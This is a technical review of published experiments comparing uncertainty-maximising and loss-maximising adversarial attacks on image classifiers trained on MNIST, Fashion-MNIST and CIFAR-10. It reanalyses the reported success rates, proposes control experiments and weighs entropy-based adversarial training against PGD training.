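| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | +1.07 points | 1.1 | 1.0 |

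All three gaps for variant A are therefore too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images, whatever the per-image results were. It is still unclear whether the FGSM gap on MNIST, about 46 images, is significant. It would be only if the two attacks had different outcomes on fewer than about 540 images.

A real gap in success rate may still be too small to matter. If an evaluator had decided beforehand to ignore gaps below 5 points, the two attacks would count as equal on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the 95% intervals for the gap are 0.8 to 2.9 points and 1.1 to 3.8 points, but not on MNIST, where the interval is 5.8 to 8.0 points. On MNIST, the uncertainty attack failed on about 40% more images than the loss attack.

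The uncertainty attack did better on clothing and worse on digits, but this may be because the networks differed, not because the pictures did. The clothing network had more units, a different training algorithm and probably a different dropout rate. With one network for each dataset, there are only three results to support a general claim about the attacks. On average, they favour the loss attack by 2.5 points, but a 95% interval based on the variation between them extends from about −8 to 13. That is far too wide to show that the attacks are equally good, or that either is better.

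On MNIST, the two attacks succeeded equally often after one large step, but ten small steps raised the loss attack's success rate by 35 points and the uncertainty attack's by only 28. The uncertainty attack may have gained less because some images reached a peak in variance before the decision boundary, or because the fresh dropout draws at each step moved them back and forth. Plotting the variance at each step of the failed uncertainty attacks would help to separate these explanations. If the variance levels off early while the prediction is still correct, a peak is the likely cause. If it is still rising at the tenth step, the attack needed more steps.

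The stopping check is another possible cause. The printed algorithm for the pure uncertainty attack computes the gradient with dropout on, but does not specify whether dropout is also on when it checks the prediction. If the check used a single run with dropout on, some attacks may have stopped at an image that the network normally classifies correctly.

### Variant B

Variant B, which lowers the variance after the first error, succeeded less often than variant A by 10.6 points on MNIST, 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. If both variants used the same dropout draws, about 14%, 15% and 5% of the images that A caused to be misclassified had returned to their original class by the end of B. The figure for CIFAR-10 may simply be lower because that attack had only five steps, which leaves little time for an image to return to its original class after an error.

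Tuna and colleagues also give a variant B of the loss attack, which keeps raising the loss until the last step, but their results table omits it. For an attacker who wants confident errors, the fair comparison is between the two B variants, with the confidence of each error recorded. Comparing variant B of the uncertainty attack with variant A of the loss attack changes both the objective and the stopping rule at once.

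### Does uncertainty make the hybrid stronger?

The hybrid's success rate was higher than the loss attack's by 2.81 percentage points on MNIST, 7.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.97 on CIFAR-10. These gaps are 5.4, 14.0 and 3.1 standard errors, and a paired comparison would give at least 4.9, 12.9 and 2.9. The hybrid really was more successful on these networks, and the reason still needs to be explained.

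The hybrid may do better partly because it uses more computation. Not counting checks of the prediction, ten steps of the loss attack take 20 passes through the network, while ten steps of the hybrid take 1,020. The same number of passes would allow 51 runs of the loss attack, with random starting points for the extra 50. To match the hybrid, the extra runs would have had to break 16% of the MNIST images that survived the first run, 41% of those from Fashion-MNIST and 16% of those from CIFAR-10. That looks achievable for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but less obviously so for Fashion-MNIST.

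Step length is another possible reason, because the hybrid moves a pixel by 2α wherever the two gradients have the same sign. If the signs don't change, such a pixel reaches the edge of the budget in three steps instead of five on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and in two instead of four on CIFAR-10. The pure attacks also have enough steps to reach the edge, so the hybrid can't move any pixel further than they can, but it has more steps left to correct the direction. This could matter most on CIFAR-10, where the attacks have only five steps.

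A loss attack with steps of 2α would still differ from the hybrid on the pixels where the loss and variance gradients have different signs. A closer control keeps the loss step and replaces the variance step with an altered copy of the loss step. At each step, the evaluator counts the pixels where the two gradients differ in sign, then flips the sign of the same number of randomly chosen pixels in the copy. For the first digit that Tuna and colleagues examined, that would be 91 of the 784 pixels. The control then moves as many pixels by 2α as the hybrid does and leaves as many in place, but which ones it leaves is random instead of depending on the variance gradient.

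A second control would test whether the hybrid's advantage comes from its use of dropout. It would replace the variance gradient with the loss gradient for the average prediction over the same 50 dropout runs. If the hybrid still caused more errors than both controls, and more than a loss attack that used the same number of passes for restarts, we could attribute the extra errors to moving in the direction of rising variance.

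I also suggest running the two pure attacks separately and counting an image as broken if either succeeds. Based on the published rates, this combined success rate could be anywhere from 84.71% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST, so it could be well above or below the hybrid's 89.92%. If it were higher, an attacker would do better to run the two attacks separately than to combine their objectives.

### The two loss-surface plots

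Tuna and colleagues based their argument for the hybrid on loss plots for two test digits. The two gradients differed most on the second digit. In its loss-gradient plot, the correct class kept a probability of at least 75%, so the network could not have misclassified any of the images. In its uncertainty-gradient plot, that probability fell as low as 44%, and the network misclassified some of the images.

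In the preprint, both axes of these plots run from −0.15 to 0.15, and 0.15 is the full MNIST budget. If the axes are multiples of the gradient signs and the images aren't clipped, then at the corner where both values are 0.15, a pixel changes by 0.30, twice the budget, wherever the two signs match. The loss and uncertainty gradients have the same sign on 88% of the first digit's pixels and 82% of the second's, while a random direction would match either gradient on only about half. The plots that combine the two gradients may therefore have the highest losses partly because they include larger changes to the image. Tuna and colleagues describe the plots as lying within the budget, so they may have clipped the images. Recomputing the highest losses with clipping would show whether larger changes contribute to them.

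Two images are also too few to estimate well how often following the uncertainty gradient produces an error when following the loss gradient does not. Even if the researchers had picked both digits at random, one such case out of two would be compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

The success rates are better evidence on this point. On Fashion-MNIST, the uncertainty version of FGSM succeeded on about 300 more images than the loss version, so it must have succeeded on at least that many images where the loss version failed. For variant A, the minimum is 170. The true numbers could be much higher, because the totals show only the difference between the two attacks. But a loss attack with a margin objective or a rescaled loss might have succeeded on many of these images.

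### The journal version

Tuna and colleagues published a revised version in *Multimedia Tools and Applications* in February 2022, with slightly different success rates.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 46.81% | 59.28% | 72.42% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.29% | 62.89% | 71.52% |
| BIM variant A, loss | 82.56% | 82.96% | 89.44% |
| BIM variant A, uncertainty | 76.09% | 84.83% | 86.77% |
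| BIM variant B, uncertainty | 65.43% | 71.71% | 82.98% |
| BIM variant A, hybrid | 85.14% | 90.13% | 91.06% |

In the journal version, every gap in success rate between the loss-maximising and uncertainty-maximising attacks has the same sign as before. For variant A, the gaps are now 6.47, −1.87 and 2.67 points, or about 11.3, 3.4 and at least 4.0 standard errors. The last figure, for CIFAR-10, is a minimum because the journal version omits the remark about using 54% of the test set. If the attacks used the full set, the gap would be 5.5 standard errors.

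The changes are small but hard to explain. The CIFAR-10 network is evidently new, since its accuracy rose to 89.07%, but the accuracies of the other two networks are the same as before. New dropout draws could explain small changes in the uncertainty attacks, but not in the loss version of FGSM, which has no random start and, with dropout off, should succeed on the same images every time. Yet its success rate on MNIST fell by 0.53 points, or about 50 images. Small differences in arithmetic might affect a few borderline images, but probably not 50. Tuna and colleagues may have retrained the network and happened to get the same accuracy, or changed the attack code. The abstract still has the old loss-based figure for MNIST, 82.59%, beside the new figure for the hybrid.

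The example of the handwritten 6 has changed too. In the preprint, the pure attacks caused an error after four steps and the hybrid after two. In the journal version, the pure attacks needed 11 and 13 steps and the hybrid needed six. This example can't have used the listed settings, because they allow only ten steps and both pure attacks would have failed. The hybrid took about half as many steps as the pure attacks in both versions, so its longer step could still explain why it needed fewer.

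### The CIFAR-10 budget

Both versions print the CIFAR-10 budget as 0.2/255, which is one fifth of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Saving the attacked image in this format would round away every change. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is 40 times as large. If the attack code applied the budget after normalisation, which divides each pixel value by about 0.225, the effective budget would be even smaller, about 0.045/255 on the original pixel scale.

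A single FGSM step of this size reportedly fooled the network on 71% of the photographs. That is surprising enough to suggest a misprint in the budget, though it is less surprising because the photographs were enlarged. An enlarged photograph has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as the original, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the logits. A misprint would not bias the comparison between attacks, provided they all used the same budget, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the success rates. They should take the budget from the code that Tuna and colleagues released with the journal version. They would also need the code for the CIFAR-10 network's dropout rate, since the printed lists of layers and training settings cover only the other two networks.

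### Follow-up and replication

In a follow-up paper, *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, Tuna, Çatak and Eskil (2022) again combine uncertainty and loss in an attack on the same three datasets. They also propose a defence against attacks that leave an image close to the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated boundary. The defence changes the image to lower the classifier's uncertainty, which should move the image back into its original class. They report that it succeeds about 95% of the time in the worst case, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

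In Variant B, lowering the variance had already produced this effect by accident, but it returned at most about 15% of misclassified images to their original class, far fewer than the defence did. Distance from the decision boundary probably explains some of the difference, since DeepFool stops very close to the boundary and a BIM step can carry an image well past it. A loss-maximising attack that continues deep into the wrong class should be even harder to reverse.

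The follow-up is not an independent check on the original success rates, and no other group appears to have published a replication. Manunza's contrary results mostly come from an attack on entropy, so they don't repeat this experiment. A replication could use the released code and record the outcome for every image, which would supply the counts missing for McNemar's test. Training several networks on each dataset from different starting weights would show whether the uncertainty attack still does better on clothing and worse on digits.

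## Checking the finding that the uncertainty attack is weaker

Manunza compared entropy ascent with PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Entropy ascent caused fewer errors than PGD on every network except an ordinary one for CIFAR-10 photographs, where both attacks reduced accuracy to zero.

### Ordinary networks

The MNIST digit classifier was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was ResNet-18, a much deeper one. Both had dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every layer except the last. PGD and the entropy attack each took 50 steps from each of 10 random starts. The budget was 0.3 with a step length of 0.01 on MNIST, and 8/255 with a step length of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

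At each step, the entropy attack raised the entropy of the average prediction from five dropout runs. It therefore used 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes per image, while PGD used 500 of each, so a shortage of computation can't explain why it did worse. The table gives accuracy under attack, with confidence intervals over three training runs.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% ± 0.3 | 94.3% ± 1.9 |
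| FGSM, loss | 6.4% ± 1.5 | 14.7% ± 3.7 |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Entropy, 10 steps, 1 start | 43.0% ± 3.6 | – |
| Entropy, 50 steps, 10 starts | 34.5% ± 7.4 | 0.0% |

On MNIST, PGD had an attack success rate of 100%, while the longer entropy attack, which took 500 steps, reached about 65%. A single FGSM step on the loss reached 94%.

If the shorter entropy attack started from the original image, as the thesis's algorithm does, its ten steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by at most 0.1, a third of the budget. It still broke about 57% of the digits. The longer attack used fifty times as much computation and had access to the full budget, but it broke only about 9 percentage points more, and the two confidence intervals overlap. PGD broke all the digits that survived, so most of them were probably within reach, and the entropy attack seems to have got stuck on them.

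### Adversarially trained networks

Manunza also trained networks on images perturbed by PGD, FGSM or entropy ascent, then ran the same two 50-step attacks on each. The last two columns show attack success rates, calculated from the accuracies with the earlier formula, $(A-R)/A$.

| Dataset and training attack | No attack | Under PGD | Under entropy attack | PGD success | Entropy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
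| MNIST, PGD | 97% | 75% | 94% | 23% | 3% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 96% | 1% | 50% | 99% | 48% |
| MNIST, entropy | 98% | 68% | 92% | 31% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82% | 49% | 76% | 40% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 84% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 88% | 46% | 60% | 48% | 32% |

The conversion assumes that neither attack corrects an image the network had already misclassified, which is doubtful for entropy ascent. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 18% of the images before the attack. If entropy ascent had corrected all of them, only 58 of the 76 points of remaining accuracy would come from the 82% of images that were originally classified correctly, and the attack's success rate would be 24/82, or 29%. PGD's success rate is at least 40%, because any corrections would raise it. PGD therefore caused more errors on this network, whatever happened to the images that were already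 wrong.

The figure of 7% is also imprecise because the network's ordinary accuracy has an interval of ±6 points. The gap between the two attacks is much more certain, since their intervals (±6 points around 49% and ±1 point around 76%) don't overlap.

The results for FGSM training come from networks that had learned to resist little besides FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, such a network correctly classified 91% of FGSM images and 84% of unattacked images, but none of the PGD images. Entropy ascent revealed the failure almost as well as PGD did on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST, where the result for entropy ascent varied greatly between training runs (50% ± 32).

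On CIFAR-10, training on entropy-raising images gave 60% accuracy against the entropy attack itself, compared with 76% for training on PGD images. Manunza suggests that entropy ascent uses less of its budget during training because it stops near the decision boundary, so the network learns to resist smaller changes. The result also fits Ledda and colleagues' argument that training against misclassification also protects a network's uncertainty, without a special defence.

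### Two explanations for the weaker attack

Manunza's main explanation is that images perturbed to raise entropy gather at the boundary without crossing it. As shown earlier, this is right for two classes, one fixed network and tiny steps, but not in general. It could explain why some digits were still classified correctly after the attack, but not the result on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy would have stayed high if the images had stopped on the correct side of the boundary.

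The thesis attributes the difference between the datasets to confidence. Networks trained on MNIST have low uncertainty, so an attack that raises uncertainty may have less effect on them. The supporting measurements come from a different network, a small Bayesian one trained on digits, whose epistemic uncertainty was around $10^{-5}$. The chapter reporting these measurements has no matching measurement for CIFAR-10.

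Low initial uncertainty should not by itself make a sign-based attack fail, unless the entropy gradient rounds to zero. The results on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network are also evidence against low initial uncertainty as the cause. Adversarial training usually lowers confidence, yet the entropy attack broke only 7% of images on that network, compared with all of them on the ordinary one.

The final entropy of the surviving digits would help tell the two explanations apart. If it is close to 0.69 or higher, the attack raised entropy but stalled near a boundary. If it is close to zero, the attack made little progress, and dividing the logits by a constant might fix that.

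### Why entropy ascent broke every CIFAR-10 image

The thesis reports complete success on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but doesn't isolate the cause, so the explanation below is an inference from the settings and from other experiments.

Step overshoot may be part of the explanation. Each CIFAR-10 step was a quarter of the budget, while each MNIST step was a thirtieth. Long steps are more likely to cross the decision boundary than to stop near it.

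The step length in pixels can't fully explain the result, though, because the attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network used the same steps. The effect of a step depends on how far it moves the logits. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that the loss rose rapidly over 20 PGD steps on an ordinarily trained model but much more slowly on two adversarially trained ones. If Manunza's networks behaved similarly, the same step could have moved an image's logits well past the boundary on the ordinary network but barely changed them on the PGD-trained one.

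Overshoot alone does not explain an accuracy of 0.0%. If images jump back and forth between the correct class and a wrong one, about half should end in the correct class, which would leave accuracy near 50%. Even if the final images were spread evenly over all ten classes, about 10% would be correct by chance. Something else must keep nearly every image in a wrong class.

Random restarts could explain the result, depending on which image the attacker keeps. Suppose each restart ends in a wrong class half of the time. If the attacker keeps any misclassified image, ten independent restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. If the attacker keeps the image with the highest entropy, and entropy doesn't indicate which side of the boundary an image is on, the probability stays at 50%. The thesis keeps the PGD restart with the highest loss and says that the entropy attack adds restarts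 in the same way. This suggests that the entropy attack keeps the image with the highest entropy, which could be confirmed from the code. If it does, the restarts don't explain the result.

Another possibility is that the reachable point with the highest entropy usually lies in a wrong class's region, which can happen when there are more than two classes. The ordinary network's confidence may also contribute, because entropy ascent pushes the input less towards the runner-up class when the network is less confident.

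A few reruns could separate these causes:

- Steps of a thirtieth of the budget on CIFAR-10, and of a quarter on MNIST, would test overshoot.
- A single start from the original image would remove any help from restarts.
- Rescaling the logits of the PGD-trained network would test whether low confidence protected it.
- Saving the prediction after every step would show whether images crossed the boundary and came back.

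A fixed step length is less of a concern for the loss attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that APGD, which varies its step length partly to avoid cycling through the same points, often did no better than PGD with a fixed step. Tuning the step length might therefore change the entropy attack's success rate much more than PGD's.

The rule for keeping images may also explain part of the disagreement with Tuna and colleagues, whose variance attack came within 7 points of the loss attack on MNIST. Their attack stopped at the first error and kept that image. An entropy attack that continued for 50 steps could return a misclassified image to the correct class.

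### Why a weaker attack can help in training

Manunza designed entropy ascent mainly for adversarial training and questions whether it should be called an attack. An attacker wants any image that the network gets wrong, while a trainer wants images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong but that still belong to their original class.

With a small budget, a perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and it is useful for training because it crosses the network's decision boundary. Problems start when the budget is large enough to change what the image shows. Manunza trained networks on MNIST with budgets up to 0.6, and a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. At such budgets, PGD-trained networks lost both ordinary and robust accuracy, while networks trained on entropy-raising images kept much more of both.

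Pagliardini and colleagues argue that no single budget suits every image. They measured the Euclidean distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to its nearest neighbour in another class and found that it varied widely. A budget small enough for the closest pairs is needlessly small for the rest. An attack that stops at the decision boundary adapts the perturbation's size to each image, so the trainer can set a large budget.

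They prove a version of this for two classes on a line, with average positions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The best boundary is the midpoint, $\omega^* = (\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$, and the current one is at $\omega$. Their training method takes a random number of entropy steps, which they model as moving each example, on average, halfway to the boundary. The average perturbed examples are then at $(\mu_1+\omega)/2$ and $(\mu_2+\omega)/2$. The optimiser picks a random point between the two perturbed examples and moves the boundary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. That point is on average at $(\omega+\omega^*)/2$, so the expected new boundary is

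$$(1-\eta)\,\omega + \eta\,\frac{\omega+\omega^*}{2} = \Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)\omega + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\omega^*$$

With classes centred on 0 and 10, a boundary at 8 and $\eta = 0.4$, the expected new boundary is 7.4, which is closer to the midpoint of 5. The formula doesn't include the budget, whereas with loss-raising perturbations, a budget of more than half the distance between the classes can produce a classifier that gets everything wrong.

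The proof assumes that perturbed examples never cross the boundary. This assumption fails for Manunza's ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of only 8/255, so the proof describes an ideal case, and evidence of a practical benefit has to come from experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues also acknowledge that, in the proof's simple setting, ordinary training finds the best boundary without any perturbations.

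### Robust accuracy after training

To test the idea on images, Pagliardini and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using perturbations from PGD, from TRADES and from entropy ascent on a single network. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, whose four attacks don't include entropy ascent. The second pair of rows uses data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as mirror images.

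| Dataset | Test budget | PGD training | TRADES training | Entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.2% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.01 | 72.9% | – | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.03 | 47.6% | – | 37.1% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 75.7% | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 39.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
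| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 58.3% | 55.1% | 49.6% |

Entropy training did best at the smaller budget on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At the larger budget, it did worse than PGD training in every case except CIFAR-10 without augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it was 10.5 points behind. The augmented result deserves more weight because augmentation raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 31.2% to 47.6%, and anyone who wanted a robust classifier would use it.

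Entropy training did keep higher accuracy on unattacked images in that comparison, at 87.5% against 83.8%. Pagliardini and colleagues judge this trade-off by averaging ordinary and robust accuracy. Entropy training averages higher at a budget of 0.01 (82.2% against 78.4%) but lower at 0.03 (62.3% against 65.7%). A second version of their method, which trains on the original and perturbed images together, was only 2.3 points behind PGD training in robust accuracy at 0.03, but its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower as well.

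The best training budgets for entropy ascent were usually larger than those for PGD, as the theory predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the best budget was 0.5 for entropy ascent and 0.2 for PGD. When AutoAttack had a Euclidean budget of 1.5 instead of a limit on each pixel, the entropy-trained network kept 27.5% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 2.8% after PGD training and 5.6% after TRADES.

Pagliardini and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average robust accuracy at the test budgets, which probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would on fresh images. Their tables also lack an important control, a loss-maximising attack that stops soon after it crosses the boundary, although they cite earlier work that trained on such attacks with competitive results. Without that control, any advantage may come from stopping near the boundary rather than from measuring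 uncertainty.

Entropy ascent looks more useful when compute limits training to one or two attack steps. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Manunza's FGSM training collapsed after about 4,700 updates, when accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell almost to zero. Training with one entropy step declined later and less severely. Entropy training with one or two steps and five dropout runs avoided the collapse at every budget tested, from 4/255 to 10/255.

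The benefit also depends on the network. Manunza repeated the ten-step comparison on CIFAR-10 with deterministic uncertainty estimation, which adds a Gaussian process to a neural network. PGD training produced slightly more robustness, and entropy training had sudden drops in accuracy. When Manunza switched off spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer can respond to its input, entropy training became stable and overtook PGD training around the 60th of 100 passes through the data.

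*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* presents a method that searches for networks that are less certain about their adversarial training images. It reports better robustness and a reduction in robust overfitting, the decline in robustness on new images as training continues. The method doesn't replace the loss attack with entropy ascent, so the results support training on less confident errors more directly than they support the entropy attack.

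### Later comparisons

No study published up to 2026 appears to have repeated Manunza's comparison of PGD and entropy ascent on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network. Manunza and the three colleagues who supervised the thesis project wrote *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty Targeted Attacks* (2021), a workshop paper on the same attack. All four also worked on the 2022 paper by Pagliardini and colleagues, so neither paper is an independent check.

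*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* comes closest to testing this finding. It suggests that an entropy attack exploited an adversarially trained model's calibration. That does not fit well with Manunza's success rate of 7%, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment on more than one kind of defence.

Other recent work covers only part of the comparison. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tests an entropy-raising attack on digits but evaluates it mainly by the entropy it reaches, and the target network has only two hidden layers of ten units each. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) measures both accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-100, but after a 20-step PGD attack, which reduced the accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training from 60.6% to 31.3%.

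*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives another reason to record confidence as well as errors in any replication. It reports attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. With a budget of only 1/255, all three lowered accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. On Manunza's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD and entropy ascent had the same success rate, but PGD may have produced confident errors and entropy ascent uncertain ones. A system that refuses uncertain images would treat these two kinds of error very differently.
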